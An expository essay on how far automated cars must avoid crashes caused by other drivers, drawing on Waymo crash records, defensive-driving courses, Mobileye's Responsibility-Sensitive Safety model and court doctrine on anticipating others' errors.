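# How far an automated car is responsible for avoiding other road users' dangerous driving

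## The question and the distinctions it needs

In an automated car, an automated driving system replaces the human driver. The system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. Such cars carry paying passengers through ordinary city traffic. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest American fleet, reports about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Other road users sometimes speed, tailgate, weave between lanes or fail to look. An automated car should plainly not do these things itself. It is much less settled how far it must anticipate them in others, and how hard it must try to get out of the way when the other driver is in the wrong.

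A hypothetical case illustrates most of the problem. An automated car with a passenger in the back seat waits at a red light, first in its lane. The road is dry, and traffic on the crossing street has a green light. Another car approaches from behind in the same lane at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Its driver is reading a message on a phone and does not slow down.

Crashes of this kind are common in the records of automated cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a traffic light. An earlier crash matches the scene almost exactly. At 2:12 on a January morning in 2025, a Waymo was waiting at a red light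 in San Francisco when a car "traveling at a high rate of speed" ran into the back of it. Nobody reported an injury. This account comes from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a copy of what Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

### Four questions about one crash

Suppose the car behind does hit the automated car. We can then ask who caused the crash, who was at fault, who could have avoided it, and who must pay. These are separate questions, but they are easy to mistake for one because, in the scene as described, most people would answer at least three of them by naming the driver on the phone. Small changes to the scene can change some of the answers and not others.

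Cause is the loosest of the four. In the barest sense, the automated car is itself a cause, since without it there would have been nothing to hit. NHTSA ran into this difficulty when it analysed a sample of 5,470 crashes. Its Crash•Stats fact sheet reports the "critical reason" for crashes, which is often the last failure in the chain of events, but warns readers not to treat it as the cause or as an assignment of fault. A vehicle can also hit the automated car without having started the crash. On the evening of 19 January 2025, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped in a queue in San Francisco, and a passenger car stopped behind it. According to another Waymo filing on Platform Aeronaut, an SUV then approached "at an extreme rate of speed" and hit the passenger car, which hit the Waymo. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that the crash involved six stopped vehicles and killed a person and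 a dog. It was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat.

Fault is narrower than causation because it requires a breach of a rule or duty that contributed to the crash. If the approaching driver has a first, unforeseeable seizure instead of using a phone, that driver still causes the crash but has probably breached no rule or duty. If the driver is using the phone but the automated car has broken brake lights, the automated car may carry part of the fault, even though it is stopped where the law requires.

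A crash is avoidable for a given road user if some action open to that road user would have prevented it. For example, if the lane beside the automated car is empty and its sensors detect the approaching car early enough to leave time to change lanes, the automated car could have avoided the crash, even though it bears no fault for it.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, built a procedure around this difference because trucking firms complained that their public records listed every crash without showing which ones they could have prevented. FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2020) defines a preventable crash as one that a driver with normal judgment and foresight could have avoided by steps within the driver's control, "without causing another kind of mishap". The agency states that its determinations assign neither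 fault nor legal liability, and federal law keeps them out of civil suits for damages. Two groups representing carriers still objected that people would confuse preventability with fault. The first eligible crash listed in FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2024) is one in which a motorist strikes a truck in the rear, as in the red-light scene.

Even this procedure does not fully separate the ideas. FMCSA deems a crash preventable if the truck was breaking an out-of-service rule before the crash or its driver lacked a proper licence. A crash can therefore count as preventable because the truck should not have been on the road, even if its driver could not have got out of the way.

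The party at fault usually pays, but not always. If the driver on the phone was delivering parcels for an employer, the employer will normally have to pay for a mistake it did not make. Under no-fault insurance like New York's, the automated car's insurer pays the basic medical costs of the passenger in the back seat, whoever was to blame. Judges may also treat machines differently from people. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when an automated car had caused them than when a human driver had, and they suspect that this could increase the liability of makers and users. Humans can also be blamed for more than they could avoid, as in the study *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Those drivers are supposed to take over at once when the automation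 fails, which people are bad at.

The argument is about whether the automated car in the scene would be obliged to avoid the crash if it could. Hardly anyone would argue that the car is at fault for stopping at a red light.

### Initiator and responder

Because "cause" and "fault" both imply blame, researchers who study crashes often prefer a more neutral pair of words. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) needed such a pair for *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, in which they replaced the drivers in real crashes, one at a time, with Waymo's software. The initiator is the road user who first does something surprising, and the responder is the one who must then react. If a driver turns left across the path of an oncoming driver who has good reason to expect them to yield, the turning driver is the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder. The paper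 adds that the label "is not a designation of fault or right-of-way".

In the red-light scene, the surprising action is the approaching driver's failure to brake. That driver is the initiator, and the automated car is the responder, although it was there first and has so far done nothing.

The definition depends on a judgment about what counts as surprising, which is hard to make in some cases. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles steered around the Waymo over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo. Its stop looks like the first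 surprising action, but four drivers had coped with it, so the SUV was arguably the initiator instead. Scanlon and colleagues allow that an initiator may never make contact with anyone, but for simplicity their study always picked one of the first two vehicles to collide, which would have excluded the Waymo.

Automated cars will be responders for as long as they share roads with people. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, give this as the reason for testing how a car responds when other people do something unexpected. Their examples range from a sudden lane change, which every driver sees often, to someone running a red light at high speed in the middle of the red phase, which few drivers ever encounter.

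An automated car responds by sensing, predicting, planning and acting in a loop that repeats many times a second. Waymo (2024) lists the sensors as cameras, radar, external microphones, and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. In the red-light scene, the sensors detect an object behind the car in the same lane, closing at 20 m/s. Prediction is harder, because every car that approaches a red light spends some time moving fast and not yet braking, and nearly all of them stop. The system has to judge when a driver is not going to brake, rather than braking late, and if it judges too early it will raise many false alarms. In planning, the system compares its options, including staying put. It then acts on its choice through the steering, brakes and motor, and can also use the horn and lights. The standard definition of the driving task, which Kusano and colleagues reproduce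 from the engineering body SAE, includes signalling and sounding the horn, so warning the other driver is part of driving.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two components within this loop. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for rapid reactions, and the other, a model trained on images and language, handles scenes that need more interpretation. The first would presumably handle a car closing fast from behind.

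Driving instructors teach nearly the same sequence to teenagers. Alabama's school standards, ALEX's *Driver and Traffic Safety Education* (2007), include "search, identify, predict, decide, execute" as a defensive driving technique.

### Defensive driving

Defensive driving means driving so as to avoid a crash despite the mistakes of others. As an organised method it began as a business. Harold Smith came out of the US Navy after the Second World War and opened a driving school in Detroit in 1948, where he taught what he called "Space Cushion Driving". In 1952, during a national promotion with Ford, he renamed the company after his method, according to Smith System's own history. Employers with large fleets of vehicles became its main customers. The method consists of five habits, which the company calls keys. Its training slides, Smith System (2015), spell them out:

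- "Aim high in steering": look at least 15 seconds ahead. Average drivers look 3 to 6 seconds ahead.
- "Get the big picture": check the mirrors every 5 to 8 seconds and keep a proper following distance.
- "Keep your eyes moving": do not rest them on one object for more than 2 seconds, because only about three degrees of the visual field are clear.
- "Leave yourself an out": stay away from clusters of traffic, keep space on all sides and anticipate what others will do.
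- "Make sure they see you": use eye contact, horn and lights, and use them in time.

The company says its methods prevent crashes, but the slides include no trial to support this. They are better evidence of what professionals teach than of what prevents crashes.

The National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, brought the idea to the general public in 1964 with the country's first Defensive Driving Course. Its *Instructor Admin Reference Guide* defines defensive driving as driving that protects life and avoids delay and expense, "in spite of the conditions around you and the actions of others". Under the guide, other people's unsafe actions do not excuse a collision. A second definition limits the driver's duty by calling a collision preventable if the driver "failed to do everything reasonable to avoid it". The guide uses "reasonable" rather than "possible" because the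 possibilities are endless, whereas a driver can learn reasonable actions and an assessor can measure them. Much of the dispute about automated cars is over whether that reasoning still holds when the driver is a computer, which can search through many more possibilities than a person can.

Both courses teach drivers to do more than obey the law. A driver who looks only six seconds ahead, never checks the mirrors and lets other cars box them in may be breaking no law. The National Safety Council asks its pupils whether it is safe to drive at 60 mph on a highway with poor visibility, where most of the traffic is doing 45, even though it may be legal.

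The guide also advises the driver of a large truck who is being tailgated to add the tailgater's following distance to the truck's own. It doesn't give a reason, but more room in front lets the truck brake gently, which gives the tailgater back some of the reaction time lost by following too closely. The truck driver compensates for someone else's bad driving by leaving a slightly longer gap.

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish this kind of avoidance from a last-second swerve. Conflict avoidance, which they describe as "normal" or "defensive" driving, is driving so that no emergency arises. Collision avoidance is urgent braking or steering once an emergency has begun. Leaving an out links the two, since a driver who has kept a space free has somewhere to swerve. At the red light, the automated car's choice of lane may matter more than anything it does after the other driver has failed to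 brake.

### Four views, and the facts that divide them

How much of this does an automated car owe to the people around it? There are four main answers.

The most limited view holds that the car must not cause crashes itself, and must allow for other people's mistakes only if those mistakes are reasonable to expect. Another holds that the car must do what a competent and careful driver would do in its place, a standard close to the duty of care that courts apply to people. A more demanding view holds that the car must avoid any danger that its sensors can detect and its controls can escape, whether or not a human could have done so. The last view holds that whoever creates a risk should bear the burden of avoiding it, so the speeding driver, rather than the people in the driver's path, bears the burden of the precautions.

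Measurement can't settle which of these moral and legal positions is right, but how much they differ in practice depends on three matters of fact.

Human drivers and automated cars differ in what they can notice. A person waiting at a light who follows Smith's advice looks in the mirror every 5 to 8 seconds, and many people don't follow it. An automated car can watch the road behind it continuously. In the red-light scene, the human and machine standards require much the same thing if careful people would usually see the approaching car, but they differ if careful people would usually miss it.

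Another question is what a driver can avoid after noticing a danger. Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* compares its system with a model of an attentive human only in "potentially avoidable" crashes, and it excludes every case in which another vehicle hits the responding vehicle from behind. It is fair to assume that a car hemmed in at a red light can't avoid such a crash, but less obviously fair to assume this of a moving car that has had a tailgater in view for a minute or more.

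The last is the harm that avoidance can cause other people. In December 2025 a Waymo in Phoenix braked and moved into the right-hand lane because a dog had run into the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI suggests that the braking may have surprised the other driver. FMCSA's proviso about not causing another mishap is meant for cases like this. The red-light scene includes a worse case, because if the automated car moves into the next lane in time, the driver on the phone continues through the red light at 45 mph into the traffic on the crossing street.

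## The view that the car must not cause crashes and need allow only for reasonable mistakes

Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, have worked out the most limited of the four views in the greatest detail. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

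No automated car can avoid every crash. If it is in the middle lane of a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, and one of them swerves or fails to brake, it may have nowhere to go. Any highway with more than two lanes will put a car in this position, so a rule against it would amount to "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) also states that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour alone. On this view, the car must therefore have a duty it can fulfil, which is never to be part of the cause of a crash and to be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

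The word "reasonable" matters because a driver who allowed for the worst that everyone else might do could never set off. Human drivers assume that others will misbehave only within limits, and courts decide afterwards whether that assumption was fair. RSS replaces these assumptions with numbers. It is meant to match human judgements of responsibility while still letting the car make progress in traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust might wait indefinitely on a busy road.

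They also want a result they can prove. They aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving, which they estimate is a thousandth of the human rate, and they calculate that demonstrating this on the road would take some 30 billion miles. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than a hundredth of that, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Proving that the planner always obeys the rules would not require those miles, although the sensors would still need testing. Wanting a proof explains much of what RSS requires of a car and what it leaves out.

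### Five rules and a safe distance

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Don't run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other people give you, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then express the rules mathematically. For the first rule, they calculate how far behind another car a driver must stay to avoid hitting it in the worst case they think the driver should prepare for. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at a rate $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear driver takes time $\rho$ to respond and may be speeding up in the meantime, at a rate of up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. The rear driver then brakes only moderately, at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$.

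If the rear car starts at speed $v_r$, it travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ during the response time and ends it at a speed of $v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, which gives the length of the braking phase. The front car also travels some way before it stops, namely $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ from its starting speed $v_f$, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

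$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

If the result is negative, any gap is safe. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear car. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

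In the red-light scene, the automated car is standing still and the rear car approaches at 20 m/s. Suppose the rear driver takes 1 second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 metres at its original speed and 1 metre more because of the acceleration. It is then moving at 22 m/s and needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car is not moving, so its stopping distance is zero. The safe gap is therefore 81.5 metres, about three quarters of which is for braking.

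The gap at the red light depends heavily on the response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians and software scientists, gives sample values with the same acceleration and braking but a response time of only 0.3 seconds. With those values the gap falls to about 59 metres.

### Who is responsible when the gap closes

In the RSS model, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars side by side in separate lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger while they keep a safe distance sideways. The moment the danger begins determines what each driver must do next, known as the proper response.

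When one car follows another, the rear car may do anything during the response time except accelerate beyond the limit. It must then brake at least at the minimum rate until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If they crash, any car that failed to make its proper response is responsible under RSS, and both cars can be responsible. Responsibility in this sense is close to fault, except that a formula defines the breach of duty.

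The driver on the phone crosses the 81.5-metre mark at 20 m/s. One second later, 61.5 metres from the automated car, this driver should be braking but is not. This breach comes about 3.1 seconds before the impact. The automated car, which is standing still, has done all that the basic rules require. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the model to the American regulator's list of typical crashes, also blames the rear car, whether the car in front has stopped, is slowing down, is moving at a steady lower speed or is speeding up.

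The front car must not create the short gap itself. Suppose it can brake at up to 8 m/s², another of Hasuo's sample values, and wants to change lanes at 10 m/s in front of a car doing 20 m/s. Under the formula, it needs a gap of about 75 metres, and if it moves over with less, it is responsible for any crash that results. The limit on the front car's braking also protects the driver behind. A car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind is responsible for that crash too.

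RSS requires much more of a car when the danger is ahead. A car with a green light has priority, but it must still stop for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so. Mobileye admits that this can have an odd result. If a driver without priority pulls out and the driver with priority has room to brake but doesn't, the model can put all the responsibility on the driver with priority. Most people would blame the one who pulled out as well. Mobileye's defence is that the model will never clear its own car where people would blame it. An automated car with priority will not take the right of way unless others give it, and one without priority may merge assertively as long as it does so safely.

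Even the most limited view therefore requires an automated car to respond to some of other road users' errors. A car that follows RSS must brake for someone who runs a red light if it has room, but the basic rules require it to do almost nothing about a driver who comes up too fast from behind.

### The duty to speed up

In a remark on their proof, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a slightly different proper response, which would also require the front car to accelerate a little when another car approaches fast from behind. They reject the idea because it could lead to contradictions, such as requiring the car to accelerate for the sake of the car behind and brake for the sake of the car ahead.

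A duty to accelerate could conflict with the way RSS calculates how a car may move. An automated car works out the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each neighbour separately, then obeys the lowest of these limits, which satisfies them all. In RSS this is called a star-shape calculation, since the car is at the centre and only the lines between it and each neighbour matter. A duty to accelerate would set a minimum, and if that minimum were higher than one of the maximums, no acceleration would satisfy both. RSS does contain one minimum, the limit on how hard a car may brake, but it causes no conflict because the braking that the rules require is always gentler than the braking that they forbid.

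To resolve such contradictions, the car would have to consider all the vehicles around it together. The paper objects that this is "expensive from computational perspective" and would need a different kind of proof. Its own proof considers two cars at a time and shows that if both make their proper responses, every dangerous situation between them ends without a collision. It then extends this result to the whole road on the grounds that a car's duties to its neighbours never conflict.

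This reason is computational, and the remark contains no moral one, such as that the front driver has a right to stay put or that making room would be unfair. Part of the reason has a moral counterpart, since it makes no sense to blame a driver for failing to brake and accelerate at once, but that rules out only an unconditional duty to speed up. One could rank the two duties, so that drivers must make room for the car behind as far as they can without hitting the car ahead. When the road ahead is empty, the two duties would never conflict. To reject even the ranked duty, one would have to argue that a driver need not make room when doing so is easy and harmless, perhaps because tailgaters could otherwise oblige everyone in front of them to hurry. People who think that whoever creates a risk should bear the burden of avoiding it argue something like this.

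The conflict can also be only apparent. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, simulate a moving road user with one neighbour accelerating towards it from behind and another cutting across its path in front. If it brakes, the one behind hits it, and if it accelerates hard, it hits the one in front, but if it accelerates gently, it avoids both. A planner that considered both neighbours together would find this solution. The example is artificial, with points moving on an open plane, and George and colleagues concede that their own method, which considers everyone together, takes too much computation for real-time use. That limitation supports the concern behind RSS.

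### What the fifth rule puts back

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the duty to speed up but restore much of it in their fifth rule. The rule applies when two cars are dangerously close and one of them has failed to make its proper response. The other car must then assume that the offender will carry on, and look for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and ends the danger. It may steer, brake or accelerate within set limits, but it must begin the manoeuvre in a way that respects its duties to every other road user. If such a manoeuvre exists, it becomes part of the car's proper response.

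Under the ranked duty, the car must make room for the driver behind it, by accelerating or changing lanes, as far as its duties to everyone else permit. This creates no contradiction, and according to the paper, the proof still holds. The duty also begins later than the rejected one, because a fast approach does not trigger it until the driver behind has failed to brake. At the red light, that leaves the automated car about three seconds.

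Read literally, the definition also covers a car that comes from behind, although the paper's example is a car that drifts sideways out of its lane. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 20 metres behind the other. With the values above and a front car that can brake at 8 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 56.5 metres, so the tailgater is in continuous breach. The paper adds that a car should not remain in a dangerous situation for long, even if no collision is coming. An automated car with a tailgater behind it and an empty lane beside it must therefore move over. If it stays and the tailgater hits it, both cars are responsible.

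Mobileye does not go this far when it applies the model to actual types of crash. It expects a "minimal evasive effort" from a driver when another car cuts in too closely or drifts towards them, even though that driver did not create the danger. When one car runs into the back of another, it names only the rear car and expects no effort from the car in front. The general definition and its application therefore differ on front-to-rear crashes, which made up most of the serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed. The definition is the better guide to what the fifth rule means, because its wording is general and the application gives no reason for an exception.

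The duty is also limited to manoeuvres that prevent the crash altogether. Suppose that the light has just turned green, the road ahead is clear, and the automated car pulls away at 2 m/s² at the moment the other driver should have started braking. It will still be hit, but at a closing speed of about 12 m/s instead of 20. Pulling away would make the impact much less severe for the passenger in the back seat, but the definition does not require it because the crash still happens.

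The definition also does not require the car to sound its horn, because it deals only with how cars move. The defensive driving courses, by contrast, treat a timely warning as part of the driver's job. More generally, the definition ignores what drivers know about each other, which Hasuo lists among the gaps that later versions should fill. Hasuo gives the example of the turn signal, since what other drivers ought to do depends on whether the car was signalling.

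### Crashes between other people

The fifth rule forbids a driver to avoid one crash by causing another. In the formal version, a manoeuvre passes this test if it breaks none of the car's own duties to the road users around it. At the red light, if the next lane is empty and the automated car can move into it in time while staying behind the stop line, it breaks no duty to anyone on the crossing street. The driver on the phone then continues into the junction and may hit somebody there. Under RSS, that would be a crash between two other parties, so the automated car must move aside regardless of what may happen in the junction.

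Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), object that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) permits a car to help cause crashes between others, because each car considers only the crashes it might itself be in. They use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to work out what the RSS rules imply. In one of their examples, a driver brakes repeatedly until the car behind does the same and a third car hits the second. In another, a driver darts across two lanes and startles someone into a collision.

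The formal argument uses a logic of "seeing to it that" something happens. A driver sees to it that something happens by choosing an action that guarantees it when another choice would not have. To refrain from causing a crash is to see to it that one does not cause it. If a driver could refrain from causing a crash and deliberately does not, a theorem of the logic makes this the same as causing it. So if RSS allows a car not to refrain from facilitating other people's crashes, it allows the car to facilitate them.

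A defender of RSS can fairly reply that the third car in the braking example hit the second because it was following too closely, so under the model the third driver broke a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users make their proper responses, no collisions occur, even between third parties. The logic also proves less than the examples suggest. Repeated braking makes a crash two cars back more likely but does not guarantee one, because the third driver could have left more room. A logic of guarantees cannot easily express that increase in likelihood.

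But the defence relies on everyone obeying the rules, and the question is what an automated car must do when somebody does not. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the basic RSS rules precisely enough for a computer to check and set five challenges for builders of verification software. One concerns what remains true when some cars do not follow the rules. The RSS proof shows that the rules are consistent with one another, but not that a car following them does little harm on a road with speeding and inattentive drivers.

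Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the fourth and fifth rules out of their analysis because they find them too vague to formalise. But the fifth rule does have a formal definition, and including it strengthens their objection. RSS at most fails to forbid something in the braking example, whereas at the red light it can require the automated car to clear the way for a collision that may be worse than the one it avoids. One remedy would be to count a foreseeable crash between other road users as "another one" under the fifth rule. The car would then have to consider all the road users together, which the star-shape calculation was meant to avoid.

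### Helpful departures from the rules

George and colleagues raise a different objection. RSS holds a driver responsible for departing from the proper response, and they argue that this goes wrong when the departure helps somebody. They propose to measure how much a road user's action restricts others. Their measure, Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR), compares the range of accelerations that another road user could choose without colliding, given what the first one actually did, with the range that would have been open if the first one had done what people normally expect. If $V_{\text{expected}}$ and $V_{\text{actual}}$ are the sizes of the two ranges, the score is in essence

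$$\text{FeAR} = \frac{V_{\text{expected}} - V_{\text{actual}}}{V_{\text{expected}}}$$

with a lower limit of −1 and an upper limit of 1. A score of 1 means that the action left the other party no way to avoid a collision. A negative score means that it gave the other party more room than expected, which the paper calls courteous.

One FeAR simulation has one road user following another and assumes that both would normally keep a constant speed. When the follower accelerates towards the leader, the follower scores 0.5, because the leader can no longer slow down safely and has lost half its options. If the leader accelerates away, the leader scores −0.1. If the leader instead brakes lightly in front of the accelerating follower, the two collide and the leader scores 0.2. Under FeAR, the front car gets some credit for making room and some responsibility for taking room away, even when the follower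 bears most of the responsibility. The basic RSS rules treat gentle braking and gentle acceleration by the front car as equally acceptable.

The objection to RSS is weaker than it sounds, because a proper response is usually a range of actions. A front car that speeds up to make room for a tailgater breaks no rule, provided that the road ahead is clear. The objection does apply at the limits of the range. If an automated car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ to save a child who runs into the road, and the car behind hits it, the automated car is responsible under RSS, though few people would say it was at fault. The limit protects drivers behind, who rely on it when they choose their following distance. But RSS assigns responsibility only by whether the car broke the limit, and has no way to weigh the child's life against damage to the cars.

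FeAR cannot determine who is at fault either, and George and colleagues do not claim that it can. They measure causal responsibility and deliberately leave out what people knew or intended, so a driver reading a message and a driver having a first seizure would get the same score for the same movement. The score also depends on a prior decision about what people normally expect. An automated car that stands still at a red light, as expected, scores zero by definition. George and colleagues suggest that the RSS proper response could serve as the expected behaviour. FeAR would then supplement RSS more than compete with it, by showing whether a departure from the proper response helped or harmed.

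RSS does better in one simulated case, where two road users accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing still between them. Each of the two scores zero because, even if it had behaved as expected, the other would still have hit the third. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation and says that such cases need a theory of group responsibility. Under RSS, which assesses road users in pairs, both of the approaching road users should have braked.

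### Who decides what is reasonable

A car that follows RSS perfectly is never responsible for a crash, but only because the model defines responsibility as a failure to follow it. The real test is whether people should accept how the model assigns responsibility. Mobileye tries to show that they should, using NHTSA's list of 37 pre-crash scenarios, which represent about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. It sets aside scenarios with only one road user, such as a loss of control, and argues that in the rest the model matches human judgement. But it relies on its own idea of common sense for that judgement, and reports no survey of drivers or comparison with decided cases.

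The required gap also depends heavily on the formula's parameters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that these trade safety against the flow of traffic. The table shows the gap that the formula requires between two cars both travelling at 20 m/s. The first row uses the values from the red-light scene and assumes that the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s². Each of the other rows changes one value.

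| Assumption | Smallest safe gap | Time at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Values as in the red-light scene | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Front car might stop instantly | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |
| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m | 1.7 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |

A driver who allows for an instant stop must treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and the paper argues that traffic could not flow normally on those terms. But if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. The paper allows the formula's values to differ between human drivers and automated cars, which usually respond faster and brake more effectively, and to change for wet or icy roads. The formula also assumes that each car has exact speeds for the others. Roohi and colleagues point out that real sensors deliver this information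 late, and they include the delay in their own version.

Where caution would slow traffic too much, RSS tends to follow what drivers already do. A car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, so it would have to stay at least that far behind the car in front to be safe against a stationary car hidden from view by that car. Drivers on highways commonly keep much less distance, and RSS allows an automated car to assume that the car in front is itself keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead of it. If the assumption proves false, the automated car must respond as soon as it can see the obstacle, but it may be too late to avoid a crash.

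Mobileye applies similar reasoning to a child who might run out from a row of parked cars. It calculates that a car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s to rule out every such collision, which it considers far too defensive. Under the test it proposes instead, the car is not responsible if it was not going unreasonably fast for the street, did not speed up after the child came into view, braked until the impact or until it stopped, and on average moved more slowly than the child. This would keep the speed at impact low in most cases, but it would allow some crashes that a slower car would have avoided.

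How assertively the car may drive is also open to interpretation. Under this view, it need not wait for a perfect gap before changing lanes. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took this to mean that an automated car must sometimes force its way in, but a year later they treated doing so as permitted rather than required.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set the values. Mobileye later proposed that the industry and the standards bodies should work them out together, probably with regulators' help. Part of that work took place at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Its standard 2846, published in 2022, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that automated cars' safety models must take into account. A model built to this standard must, for instance, allow for the possibility that the car ahead will brake. The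 standard turned the "reasonable assumptions" of the RSS paper into something that engineers can check, without making RSS itself compulsory.

Hasuo, writing while the standard was still being prepared, explains why companies want such a boundary. A manufacturer that cannot tell where its responsibility ends faces liabilities of unknown size, which may keep it from deploying automated cars. Under RSS, it can say that a car that followed the rules is not responsible. The boundary also helps passengers and other drivers, because they can know in advance what the car will do. But manufacturers gain whenever the standard classes a mistake as unreasonable, because their cars then need not allow for it, and this is a good reason for someone else to choose the numbers.

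## The view that the car must do what a competent and careful driver would do

Courts have had to decide for about a century how far a driver must allow for other people's mistakes, and regulators have largely adopted the courts' answer for automated cars. On this view, the car must do more than follow the traffic rules, because careful drivers also watch for people who break them. But it need not avoid every crash it conceivably could, because courts do not require that of human drivers.

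### What courts expect drivers to anticipate

In Salaam v Abramovic (2010), the British Columbia Court of Appeal considered a driver in a "dominant position", meaning one with the right of way. In the passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, the court said that drivers are "generally entitled to assume" that others will follow the rules. It encouraged defensive driving but held that this is not necessarily the standard for negligence. A driver does not breach the duty of care merely by failing to take "extraordinary steps" or show exceptional proficiency. The same court repeated the point about extraordinary steps in Chavez-Salinas v Tower (2022), which Alexi excerpts in *What is the test for servient driving in a motor vehicle collision?*

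In London Passenger Transport Board v Upson (1949), a woman walked onto a pedestrian crossing when the lights were against her. A stationary taxi hid her from the driver of an approaching bus, which hit her. The House of Lords held the bus operator liable because its driver had broken a regulation on approaching crossings. Lord Uthwatt also rejected the idea that drivers may assume others will take reasonable care, since everybody knows that many do not. He said a driver need not anticipate every kind of folly but may not ignore "the teachings of experience as to the form those follies commonly take".

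The two judgments are closer than they look, because the Canadian court wrote "generally" and Lord Uthwatt limited the duty to common follies. Steinberg (2010), in *CASE COMMENT*, a lawyer's note on Salaam from the day of the judgment, took the decision as a warning that unreasonably insisting on right of way can make a driver liable. He wrote that a driver who is 75 percent right can still be 25 percent wrong and have to pay in proportion.

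In Walker v Brownlee (1952), the Supreme Court of Canada explained when a driver who has the right of way shares the blame for a crash. The driver who failed to yield must prove that the other driver knew of the danger, or should have known of it by taking reasonable care. That driver must also prove that the other then had enough time to avoid the crash by doing what a reasonably careful and skilful driver would have done. The court added that any doubt should not favour the driver who failed to yield.

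German and Swiss lawyers reach much the same result through the principle of trust. A driver who obeys the rules may trust others to obey them too, unless there is a particular reason for doubt. The mere presence of some people is such a reason. Under Germany's road traffic regulations, a driver near children, older people or people who need help must slow down and be ready to brake, to rule out any danger to them. Article 26 of the Swiss Road Traffic Act requires special care towards similar groups, and also whenever there are signs that a road user will not behave correctly. Swiss courts add that drivers who are breaking the rules themselves cannot rely on the principle. An automated car that keeps to the speed limit will usually be able to rely on it.

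All these court rulings and statutes amount to one test. A driver must guard against another person's error when experience shows that kind of error is likely in that place, or when something visible suggests that this person is about to make it. The driver must then do what a careful driver would have had time to do.

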